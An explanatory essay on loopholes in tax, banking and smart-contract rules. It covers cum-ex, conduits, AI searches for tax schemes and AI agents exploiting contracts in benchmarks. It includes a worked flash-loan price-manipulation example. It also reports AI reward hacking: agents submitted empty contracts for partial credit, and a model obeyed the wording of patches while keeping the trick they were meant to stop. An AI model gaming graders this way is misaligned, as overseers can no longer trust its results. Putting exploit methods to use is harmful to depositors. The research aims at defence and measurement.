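In cum-ex trades, two parties claimed refunds of a tax that only one of them had paid. Suppose a German company pays a dividend of €100 on a share and sends €25 to the treasury as tax. Some shareholders can reclaim that €25. A trader sells a share just before the dividend date, with the right to the dividend ("cum"), but delivers it just afterwards, without that right ("ex"). The buyer and the original owner can both appear to have owned the share on the dividend date. Both reclaim €25, so the treasury collects €25 and pays out €50.

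The traders had a legal argument. The German lawyer Sebastian Heinrichs explains in *Cum-ex the final decision* that many people relied on a 1999 ruling by the Federal Fiscal Court. They took it to mean that a buyer on the stock exchange could own a share for tax purposes before the trade settled. If so, one share could briefly have two owners. The court's interpretation of the law had helped to create the apparent loophole.

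Germany's banking association warned the finance ministry about duplicate refunds in 2002, but Germany did not fully close the gap until 2012. BloombergQuint's *Cum-Ex Trading Strategy Was Criminal, Germany's Top Court Rules* cites lawmakers' estimate that Germany may have lost more than €10 billion by then. DW puts the losses across Europe at over €55 billion.

The traders argued that they had only used a loophole. One of them, Sanjay Shah, told the investigative newsroom Correctiv that if there were a sign in the street reading "please help yourself", somebody would. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this defence and ruled that the trades were criminal tax evasion. In April 2022 the court confirmed a case against a bank's head of accounting, who had signed or approved returns claiming refunds that were not due, according to PwC's *Cum-ex trading is tax evasion*. The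 Federal Fiscal Court also ruled against the trades.

### Bank conduits before 2008

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. A typical requirement was $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary company loans. Capital is expensive, so banks looked for ways to earn money from loans while holding less capital.

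A bank could set up a conduit, a separate company that bought loans and other assets with money borrowed from investors for a few weeks or months at a time. The bank promised to provide money if investors refused to renew their lending. From 2004, US rules required only $0.80 of capital for every $100 covered by many such promises, a tenth of what the bank needed for loans it made itself. With $8 billion of capital, it could make $100 billion of loans directly or guarantee $1 trillion of assets in conduits.

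The lower requirement would have made sense if the guarantees had covered only temporary shortages of cash, but they also protected investors from most losses. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had used conduits for $1.3 trillion of assets. The banks designed the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and banks with less capital did this more. The published paper calls regulatory arbitrage "an important motive", while an earlier version called it the main motive.

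In 2007 investors stopped renewing their loans to conduits, and the banks bore the losses. The $1.3 trillion is the value of the assets involved, not the damage, and conduits were only one part of the financial crisis. Regulators already knew how conduits worked, since they had written the 2004 rule, but US regulators did not remove the special treatment until 2010.

### Judges who can reject a literal reading

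Karl Sims's simulated swimmers kept their scores no matter how they got them, because no one could overrule the program during a run. Smart contracts, which are programs that move money by fixed rules, usually apply their rules just as literally. In contrast, a judge can review a tax claim years later and consider what the legislature was trying to achieve.

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it under the rules for reorganising businesses, dissolved it within a week and kept the shares. Each step fitted the wording of the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court still upheld the tax on a dividend, because the second company's only business had been to transfer the shares.

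Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction has to pass two tests:

- It must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax.

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials or courts cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it breaks no specific provision. The test in Britain's 2013 rule is hard to meet because the tax authority has to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable way to act.

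These powers are useful only if officials learn of a scheme. Suppose a scheme saves a taxpayer an amount T, officials detect and defeat it with probability q, and the penalty is a fraction f of the tax. The taxpayer's expected gain is:

T − q(1 + f)T

A scheme makes money on average whenever q, the chance of defeat, is below 1/(1 + f), where f is the penalty as a share of the unpaid tax. The US penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. The scheme therefore pays on average unless the chance of defeat exceeds 83% with disclosure or 71% without it. If officials catch only one user in ten, a scheme that would lose every court case still gains an average of $880,000 for each $1 million of tax avoided with the 20% penalty, or $860,000 with the 40% penalty. These figures leave out interest, advisers' fees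 and the risk of prison.

Compulsory disclosure raises q. US taxpayers and their advisers must report their involvement in "listed transactions", schemes that the US tax authority (the IRS) has publicly identified as abusive. Britain has required promoters to report many new schemes since 2004. Officials can use these reports to decide where to look, but a promoter who thinks a scheme falls outside the definition may not report it.

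Officials sometimes act much faster than legislators. Bruce Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code* (Schneier on Security) describes a 2017 US law that limited property tax deductions from 2018. Some people tried to avoid the limit by paying their 2018 tax early, but the IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this usually would not work. When Schneier wrote, Congress had still not corrected an admitted mistake in the same law that affected military families. Other loopholes become normal because nobody either approves or closes them.

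Judges defeated only cum-ex among the three arrangements described above. It depended on claiming refunds of tax that nobody had paid, which a court could treat as a false claim. The Double Irish depended on real differences between national laws, and the conduits depended on a capital rule that regulators had deliberately adopted. A judge who interprets a rule by its purpose cannot easily remove a benefit that officials chose to allow.

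### The cost to legal certainty

People should be able to work out what they owe before they act. If an official can reject an arrangement that follows every written rule, taxpayers have to guess how the official will later judge its purpose. The official may also misjudge that purpose or favour the treasury. Honest companies might then avoid useful transactions, while rich ones pay lawyers for a legal opinion that partly protects them.

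The objection is stronger in criminal cases. Financier Worldwide's *Cum-ex* criticises German legislators and courts for preventing the time limits on cum-ex cases from expiring, and calls some of their actions "questionable". Someone can think the trades were fraudulent and still object to the state changing the time limits afterwards.

Defenders of purpose-based rules can reply that precise wording also gives certainty to people looking for loopholes. An economic substance test gives someone who creates a company for six days good reason to hesitate, while someone who buys a factory to make goods has little to fear from it. Tax authorities can give rulings in advance, and a demanding test such as Britain's limits officials' discretion. Speck (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, points out that tax law often considers purpose, as criminal law does.

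The reply is convincing for artificial transactions, but less so for arrangements with both a commercial and a tax purpose. Discretion also does not prevent errors in interpretation, as the 1999 cum-ex ruling shows. The main advantage of discretion is that one decision can defeat variations that legislators did not foresee.

### Searches with formal rules

Before language models could read statutes well, researchers translated small parts of the law into code and searched it for loopholes. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) evolved tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions among related businesses, together with audit policies. Schemes were scored on reducing tax without attracting an audit, and audit policies on catching the schemes. As the audits adapted to one scheme, others became more successful, so the two populations cycled repeatedly.

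The researchers tested their method on iBOB, a known scheme that uses transactions within a group to raise the recorded cost of an asset. When someone later sells the asset, the higher cost reduces the taxable gain or creates a loss that exists only on paper. The experiment showed how schemes and audits could adapt to each other, but the researchers did not find a new loophole.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, searched for ways to organise a multinational company. Their program could create subsidiaries and transfer or license a patent, and it calculated the tax under selected US and European laws. Every complete plan earned the same revenue: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Large differences in profit after tax therefore pointed to possible loopholes.

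The most profitable group of plans used two Dutch tax provisions about 14 times as often as the next group. A second program looked for features the profitable plans shared and found an Irish company managed from Bermuda that licensed its patent to a Dutch company, which is the core of the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich scheme. But the researchers had chosen the countries, laws and actions with that scheme in mind, so the program had far less to search than it would in a real tax code.

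### Searches with language models

In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed "Shelter Check", an AI system that would help governments find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) lists the IRS, Congress, courts and academic researchers as Shelter Check's intended users. In 2025 Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested how close language models were to making the system work.

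The researchers assembled 36 known US tax schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list. Preparing each one took an expert at least nine hours, because public descriptions leave out important steps. In one test, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 received the relevant legal texts, some facts about a taxpayer and a goal, and had to invent a scheme. An expert judged 11 of o1-preview's 36 proposals fully workable, and 7 of Claude 3.5's 36.

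One of o1-preview's proposals appears to be new. It combines an investment fund with two bets, one of which loses what the other gains. The fund's ownership changes between the sales of the two bets, so the taxpayer receives most of the loss and little of the gain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues did not find the same scheme in court decisions or IRS documents, but tax advisers keep their plans secret. No court has tested the scheme.

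The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that it clearly would not work, but Claude 4 still judged 20 of the 36 altered schemes viable, and OpenAI's o3 judged 12 viable. If Claude 4 screened all 72 invented proposals, accepting unworkable ones at the same rate and workable ones 97% of the time, as it did with the unaltered schemes, it would pass about 17 of the 18 workable proposals and 30 of the 54 others. A tax office would still need an expert to reject nearly two-thirds of the proposals that passed, whereas a search for software flaws gets much clearer feedback when a program crashes.

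Another model of that generation, GPT-4o, struggled to find a known inconsistency in the US tax code without expert guidance, according to *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025). These tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much better at reasoning and at finding software flaws, so the scores are out of date.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary training could lead a model to find loopholes without being asked. They took 32 sets of real rules, including rules on finance, immigration and airline tickets, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. A model wrote plans to score highly under each set, and another model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch to the rules and training continued.

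The trained model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the removed amendments. The same model without this training found 54% when the researchers sampled an equal number of plans, so training added about 7 percentage points. The model may already have read about many of the loopholes. In the airline case, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments, several of which concern well-known tricks such as leaving a connecting flight early.

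After Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's plans matched no amendment on their list. Some may be new loopholes, but others may be impractical or may match reforms missing from the list. The researchers therefore want experts to check these plans before anyone relies on them.

When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five cases, the model kept finding loopholes despite the patches. Its later plans often obeyed the wording of a patch while still using the trick it was meant to stop. But the simulation had no court to reject a plan for defeating the purpose of a rule, so it tested written patches without the main defence that real law provides.

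The clearest reports of newly discovered flaws concern German regulations. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (2026), Felix Ringe and Linus Folkerts describe flaws that they found with language models and that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. Germany's constitution requires each regulation to name the statute that authorises it, and any provision that the named statute does not cover is void. The models found provisions that appear to fail this test. One of them, which took effect in August 2026, makes certain documents about occupational diseases confidential.

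These flaws are not ways to avoid tax, and a court would still have to decide whether the provisions are void. But they suit a machine search because a model can compare each provision with the authority the regulation cites. They may also be harder for a judge to excuse, because the formal requirement here is part of the constitution. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) uses its title for unknown legal flaws that would immediately disrupt government or society if exploited. The published German examples are milder because Ringe and Folkerts released only flaws they thought would not cause serious harm.

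### Schneier's prediction

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) argues that AI will find loopholes faster than institutions can close them. In his summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, he warns that governments have no way to deal with an AI that finds hundreds of loopholes in tax or financial rules. Digital Today quotes him as saying that investment banks are probably already searching tax codes in secret, and that nobody knows whether they will find 10 loopholes or 1,000.

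The three cases support his claim that closure is slow:

| Arrangement | In use or known by | Rules changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Irish | About 2000 | 2015 for new users, end of 2020 for existing ones | 15 to 20 years |
| Cum-ex in Germany | 2002 | 2012 | 10 years |
| US treatment of bank conduits | 2004 | 2010 | 6 years |

These loopholes stayed open much longer than 43 days, Verizon's median time for fully patching a known exploited software vulnerability. But they are famous failures, and so weak evidence about the average loophole. The IRS, by contrast, stopped most early property-tax payments almost at once. Officials also knew about all three famous loopholes for years before closing them. Governments were slow because they disagreed, feared losing business or did not see the danger, so a machine that found the loopholes sooner would not necessarily have helped.

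If well-known loopholes stay open for years, large companies may not need AI to find new ones. AI could matter more by making existing schemes cheaper to use. A scheme that needs 100 hours of advice at $1,000 an hour costs $100,000, which makes no sense for someone who would save $5,000 in tax, but it might if AI could do the work for $50. A loophole that only a few hundred companies can afford to use today would then cost the treasury far more, even with no new loopholes, because many more taxpayers could use it.

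The machine searches only partly support the prediction of hundreds of new loopholes. Most of their confirmed successes are known schemes. The new results are one apparently workable tax scheme, some unmatched plans in a simulation and a collection of German provisions that no court has ruled on. The public record probably understates what AI can find, because banks have a strong incentive to hide profitable schemes and researchers withhold harmful ones. Schneier cited the German findings in *AIs Hacking the Law* (November 2026) as an early demonstration of his argument.

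Courts could defeat many machine-made tax schemes with a single ruling if the schemes shared a weakness, such as having no purpose except to save tax, but they can't reject a scheme that nobody notices. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a forecast that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find some tricks beyond human understanding, and argues that penalties alone would not prevent this. Disclosure rules would help only if the people using the AI understood its plan well enough to report it.

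Legislators can use the same searches on a draft before it becomes law. Scott Shapiro, a law professor at Yale, approaches the problem through the tools that software engineers use to check programs. His *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) describes how Microsoft used one to catch faults in device drivers before releasing them. Schneier warns that politicians may not remove a loophole found in a bill. But some repairs should be uncontroversial. If the German confidentiality rule is void only because the government cited the wrong authority, officials could have corrected the citation before publishing the rule.

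## Theft from smart contracts

A smart contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, and no judge or tax official reviews the payment.

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks and check one another's work, so nobody can secretly change an old entry. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, stores programs as well as payments, and anyone can run one of these programs by sending a transaction to its address. Computers that start from the same records and process the same transactions in the same order get the same result (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*).

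Decentralised finance uses smart contracts to do the work of banks and exchanges. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a shared pool, and a program lends or trades it according to a formula. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) puts the value held in such contracts at more than $111 billion.

### Loans that last one transaction

In a flash loan, the borrower takes out and repays the money within a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore needs no collateral, and someone with almost no money can briefly control millions.

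Thieves often combine a flash loan with a contract that trusts a price they can move. Take an invented exchange that holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. Like many real ones, it sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

tokens × dollars = 100,000,000

The price is the ratio of the exchange's dollars to its tokens, or $100 per token. An attacker takes out a flash loan of $900,000 and spends it on tokens. The exchange now holds $1,000,000 and 100 tokens, so its quoted price is $10,000. A separate lending contract uses that price to value deposits and lends half the value of each. The attacker deposits 50 tokens, which were worth $5,000 before the purchase, and borrows $250,000. The attacker then sells the other 850 tokens back to the exchange for $894,737, repays the flash loan, abandons the deposit and keeps about $244,700 before fees.

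Both contracts ran as programmed, and as with the Double Irish, the flaw appears only when someone combines them. The lending contract's programmers could prevent the theft by using the average price over the previous hour, which a single transaction cannot change much.

### Unlimited tests on a copy

Of the real systems considered so far, smart contracts most resemble the simulators in which Karl Sims's creatures evolved. They apply their rules literally. Their records are public, so anyone can copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and try attacks on the copy. A searcher can make as many attempts as their computing power allows, and nobody else sees the failures. After each attempt, the copy shows exactly how much money the attack would have made. An attack that works on a fresh copy will usually work on the real blockchain too, which makes this a clear case of what Nathan Lambert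 calls "sim=real".

The *Q\*bert* program could repeat its trick until time ran out, but a thief can empty a contract only once, and another thief may do so first.

### The DAO in 2016

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum run by a smart contract instead of managers. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. A security company had reviewed the code. In June one of the fund's developers announced that a recently publicised type of bug put none of its money at risk.

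Five days later, an attacker exploited a bug of that type. When an investor withdrew money, the fund's contract sent the payment first and reduced the investor's recorded balance afterwards. The recipient of a payment can be another smart contract, whose code runs when the money arrives. The attacker's contract responded to each payment by requesting another before the fund's contract had reduced the balance. In principle, someone entitled to 10 ether could withdraw 10 ether repeatedly until the fund was empty. Programmers call this reentrancy, and the usual fix is to reduce the balance before sending the payment.

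The flawed code had been in use for roughly seven weeks when the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. But the fund's rules locked the stolen ether in a linked account for several weeks. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the fund's remaining ether to safety. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. A minority refused to alter the records, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

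Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the code had permitted the withdrawals, much as cum-ex traders said they had only used a loophole. Ethereum's users in effect overrode the code, as a judge might have. They had an unusually strong reason to, because the fund held about a seventh of all ether.

### Balancer in 2025

On 3 November 2025, thieves attacked Balancer, a group of exchange contracts that had operated for years. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Balancer lost $128.64 million on six blockchains in under 30 minutes.

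The flaw was a rounding error. Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers, and Balancer's code always rounded down at a step where it should sometimes have rounded up. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, a comment in the code described the effect as "expected to be minimal". It was minimal for ordinary amounts, since rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 changes it by less than 0.0001%, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 removes 9%. The attacker created conditions in which the error was large, then repeated trades in batches until the contract badly mispriced its own tokens. The energy errors that Sims's twitching swimmers exploited also built up over many small steps.

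Balancer had offered this kind of pool since 2022, so the flaw was probably about three years old. Several companies had audited Balancer's code, including OpenZeppelin. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenZeppelin, write that its audits covered earlier versions that did not yet contain the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) argues that the simple rule of rounding in the contract's favour is no longer enough. It recommends automated tests with unusual inputs, plus monitoring and secondary controls to limit the damage from any flaw that remains.

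Within days, people had recovered about $33 million. According to AMBCrypto, StakeWise, another financial service, reclaimed $20 million, and Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, recovered $12.8 million by changing its software, as Ethereum had done in 2016. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the recovery at about $45 million of more than $125 million lost, counting losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code. The value held in Balancer fell from $443 million to $186 million. The theft explains only about half of that fall, and customers probably withdrew the rest.

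### Contracts with and without a known flaw

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of whether AI agents can steal money from smart contracts. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain from before the theft, the contract's code and a million units of the blockchain's currency, and had an hour to make a profit. Ten models had eight attempts each. Together they exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

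Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves attacked after its training data ended, so memory does not explain the result, although the models may have read about the older thefts during training.

Xiao and colleagues then searched for unreported flaws. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain over six months. They kept only tokens with recent trades, public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges, which left 2,849. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, searched each contract once, and each model found two exploitable flaws.

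| | Previously attacked contracts | Recent contracts with no known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts searched | 405 | 2,849 |
| Contracts exploited | 207 | 2 |
| Share exploited | 51% | 0.07% |
| Simulated takings | $550.1 million | $3,694 |
| Takings per contract | $1.36 million | $1.30 |

GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so its profit was $218, or less than eight cents per contract. The agents exploited about 730 times as large a share of the previously attacked contracts, and took about a million times as much money from each. The reason becomes clear if the share exploited is split into two factors:

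share exploited = share with a flaw × chance of exploiting a flaw that is there

Every contract in the benchmark has a flaw, because Xiao and colleagues chose contracts that thieves had already robbed. The agents' 51% success rate on the benchmark therefore measures only their skill. Their success rate in the scan also depends on how common flaws are. If the agents could exploit 51% of the flaws in the scanned contracts too, about four of the 2,849 contracts, or 0.14%, had a flaw.

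This is a rough estimate. The agents had fewer attempts in the scan, and flaws that thieves have not yet used may be harder to find. With only two finds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 contract in 12,000 to 1 in 400. But even the highest of these rates is about 200 times lower than the benchmark's.

Other people soon found both flaws. One contract had a function that was meant only to calculate a user's reward but also credited it to them, so anyone could create tokens by calling it repeatedly. Its developers did not answer Xiao and colleagues' warning, and an anonymous rescuer took the money and returned it to its owners. The other contract let anyone claim a token's trading fees if its creator had not named a recipient. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

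### Other tests of AI agents

Gervais and Zhou had earlier built A1, a system that lets a language model read a contract, write an exploit, run it on a copy of the blockchain and learn from the result. They tested six models twice on each of 36 past thefts, or 432 runs, with up to five attempts per run. On the 27 thefts where they could compare A1 with ItyFuzz, a conventional fuzzer, A1 succeeded on 17 and ItyFuzz on 10. Of the $9.33 million taken in total, $8.59 million came from one contract.

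The best model succeeded in 54% of its runs, which cost $3.59 each. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, as Gervais and Zhou assume, an attacker would have to scan about 1,850 contracts and spend about $6,600 per success. Using somewhat different assumptions, Gervais and Zhou calculate that attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if defenders earn a reward of a tenth of the money at risk.

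A1 also shows that defenders may have little time. Of the 18 flaws whose age Gervais and Zhou could measure, 15 had existed for more than an hour before the theft. They write that half had existed for more than 24 days, but their table of success rates fits 24 hours much better. According to that table, the best model would have produced a working exploit before the thief did 46.5% of the time if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% if it started a day late, and 21% if it started a week late.

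OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 117 flaws that auditors found in 40 projects, mostly in public competitions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. These flaws came from audits, so many may never have been usable against a live contract. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the collection and judged that at least four flaws rated high severity are not exploitable in practice.

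Peng and colleagues got a very different result when they tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Agents struggled to combine loans, approvals and trades in the right order, and some gave up after repeated failures.

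Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap between this result and the 13 of 20 that Opus 4.5 exploited in SCONE-bench. Xiao and colleagues, like Gervais and Zhou, gave their agents enough starting money that they did not need flash loans, whereas Peng's agents had to arrange the money themselves.

A later, larger test also makes the zero look unrepresentative. For *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real thefts and told the agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. On a set of 200 cases, the best agent scored 43.7%, where 100% would mean matching the real thief's profit every time. It took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Without the hints, the best agent identified 37.5% of the flaws. Claude Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8% on thefts from 2025 or later, which were too recent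 to be in its training data.

Agents exploited this test as well as the contracts. An early version gave partial credit for any code that compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts to get that credit. Huang and colleagues removed the partial credit.

The most successful system so far is EvoPoC, which gives a language model an organised collection of knowledge about past flaws and checks each planned attack before running it. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts and found 21 previously unknown flaws. Developers acknowledged or repaired 16 of the new flaws, which helped protect $70.6 million. Contracts holding large sums therefore still contain flaws that AI can find, even though the scan of small tokens turned up only a few thousand dollars. The models in all these tests are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

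### Why surviving contracts are harder targets

A contract that holds $100 million attracts far more thieves than one that holds $1,000. If the larger contract has gone years without a theft, many skilled people have probably tried and failed to rob it. OpenAI notes that widely used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit than the ones in the EVMbench test.

A simple model shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 20% of new contracts have an exploitable flaw, and each month thieves empty 30% of the flawed ones that remain. After *n* months, the share of surviving contracts with a flaw is:

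0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ)

After a year, about 0.34% of the contracts that still hold money are flawed. This share has fallen, even though nobody has repaired anything, because flawed contracts have lost their money.

The model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that one flaw in 20 is so obscure that thieves find only 1% of such flaws each month. After three years, about 0.9% of the surviving contracts still have a flaw, and nearly all of these flaws are obscure. Balancer's rounding error may have been one such obscure flaw. An AI that can find obscure flaws would then have rich targets that earlier thieves had missed, so a contract's long survival is weaker evidence that it is safe from a new kind of searcher.

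New contracts have no such record. Xiao and colleagues mention one that lost $9.6 million about two and a half hours after launch. In their data, the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and had almost no relation to how complicated the code was or how long it had been in use.

### Defenders and code that cannot change

Most defence has to happen before launch. Developers pay companies to audit their code, or hold competitions for independent auditors to find flaws. Peng and colleagues recommend AI scans as an extra check. In their tests, nearly every agent noticed the common flaws, but the best agent missed more than half of the flaws in EVMbench.

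After launch, many projects offer bounties to people who report flaws. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports that, according to the bounty company Immunefi, researchers found 37 critical vulnerabilities with help from AI in November 2026 alone. But the rewards can be tiny. Liang and colleagues earned $2,900 for the flaws that put $70.6 million at risk, while a thief could have earned thousands of times as much from them.

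The code of an ordinary smart contract is permanent, so its developers can't patch a flaw. They can avoid this problem by giving users the address of a proxy, a small contract that passes each request to another one. To repair a flaw, they direct the proxy to a corrected version. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, 153 (28%) had a proxy. Owners of the others could at best stop using the contract and ask customers to move their money.

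Writing a patch is also difficult. In Huang and colleagues' tests, no agent produced a working patch in more than about a quarter of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also let ordinary users use the contract as before. Many patches rejected every request.

Some contracts have an emergency pause. Catenaa describes a September 2025 incident at Venus, a lending service, where quick detection and a decision by its governing members prevented permanent losses. Pausing was less effective at Balancer, which announced that many of the affected pools were too old for its pause function to work.

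When nobody can pause or repair a contract, rescuers sometimes exploit the flaw themselves and return the money, as volunteers did with The DAO. They have to act before a thief does, often without the owner's permission. Many developers are anonymous. Xiao and colleagues could find no way to contact one developer, and a thief later took that developer's trading fees.

Proxies and pauses also create a new risk, because someone must hold the secret keys that control them. A thief who steals those keys can replace the contract's code with a version that pays the thief. A project that makes its contract repairable therefore depends more on the people and computers that guard its keys.

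### Losses compared with the value held

Headline figures for cryptocurrency theft usually combine losses from contract flaws with losses from stolen keys and deceived employees. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that thieves took $3.4 billion in 2025. Fortune (2025) attributes more than two-thirds of the year's total to three thefts. About $1.4 billion came from one exchange, Bybit, where thieves tampered with the system that staff used to approve transfers. Another $713 million came from individuals' wallets. That leaves at most about $1.3 billion for contract flaws, and some of that also involved stolen keys.

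Liang and colleagues cite $3.6 billion in losses from contract flaws alone in 2025. That exceeds Chainalysis's total for all types of theft, so it probably includes losses with other causes.

Immunefi counted $8.84 billion in losses across 377 incidents from January to November 2026, according to Basis Desk. Stolen keys and attacks on companies' systems accounted for $7.3 billion, most of it presumably from the Binance theft in October. Contract flaws could therefore account for at most the remaining $1.5 billion.

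| | 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All thefts | $3.4 billion | $8.84 billion |
| Most that contract flaws could account for | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| As a share of $111 billion held | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The figures for the two years come from different companies that used different methods, so the small rise may not be real. The value held also changes with cryptocurrency prices. If it averaged $70 billion in 2026, the share for that year would be 2.2%.

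Chainalysis found that losses from attacks on decentralised finance stayed low in 2025 even as the value held there recovered. In earlier years, successful attacks had usually increased with the amount of money held. Chainalysis suggested that security may have improved, according to The Block. The pattern could also arise if more of the money now sits in old contracts that have already survived attempts at theft.

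An average loss of 1% or 2% a year also poorly predicts what any one depositor will lose. Most depositors lose nothing in a given year, but those whose contract is robbed can lose everything in half an hour. A few enormous thefts dominate the total, so the mean theft in Huang and colleagues' collection was $2.1 million, while the median was $49,000.

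## Financial markets, where competition removes opportunities

A thief who empties a smart contract ends the opportunity because no money is left to take. A trader who exploits a wrong price on a stock exchange also ends the opportunity, but by correcting the price, so no programmer or official has to notice the mistake or agree to fix it.

Financial markets show what happens when thousands of well-paid people search the same system at once. A mispriced share resembles a flaw in that a searcher can find it and profit from it, but it doesn't strictly meet the definition used so far, because exchanges don't try to stop people from buying cheap shares.

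### How a trade corrects a price

The efficient-market hypothesis, in the economist Eugene Fama's words, is that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information" (quoted in Grossman and Stiglitz, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, 1980). If the hypothesis is true, a price can still turn out to be wrong when news arrives, but nobody can use available information to earn more, on average, than a fair reward for the risk they take.

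Suppose a share costs $90 and a trader works out from the company's accounts that it is worth $100. Every 10,000 shares the trader buys push the price up by $1. If the trader keeps buying until the price reaches $100, they will have bought 100,000 shares at an average of $95, for a gain of $500,000. Anyone who reaches the same conclusion a day later is too late to profit from it. The mispricing yields $500,000 in total, however many people discover it, whereas Karl Sims's swimmers gained free energy with every twitch.

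Grossman and Stiglitz argue, however, that competition cannot make markets perfectly efficient when information is costly. If prices reflected all information, traders who paid for research would do no better than those who only looked at prices, so everyone would stop paying. Prices would then reflect none of that information, and research would become profitable again. Markets instead settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with enough mispricing left to pay the people who search for it.

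In their model, each trader can pay a cost *c* to learn something about an asset's future value. The others see only the price, and they can't tell whether it rose because informed traders were buying or because fewer shares happened to be on sale. In equilibrium, the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is:

hidden share = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variation in value that research can predict divided by the variation it can't. If research can predict half of the variation, *n* is 1. In that case, if *ac* is 0.05, the price fails to reflect about 10.5% of what the informed traders know. If research becomes ten times cheaper, that share falls to about 1%. A trader who gets a cheaper way to search, such as a better AI model, can profit at first, but less is left to find once rivals have it too.

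### Returns after publication

An anomaly is a pattern in past prices that seems to predict returns beyond the reward for risk. Academics publish the anomalies they find, so researchers can study what happens once an opportunity becomes public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 anomalies from 80 studies. For most, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and short-selling the fifth with the lowest. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price.

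Returns were 26% lower after the period that the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication. An anomaly that originally earned 1% a month would therefore change as follows:

| Period | Return per month | Return per year, compounded |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.00% | 12.7% |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 0.74% | 9.3% |
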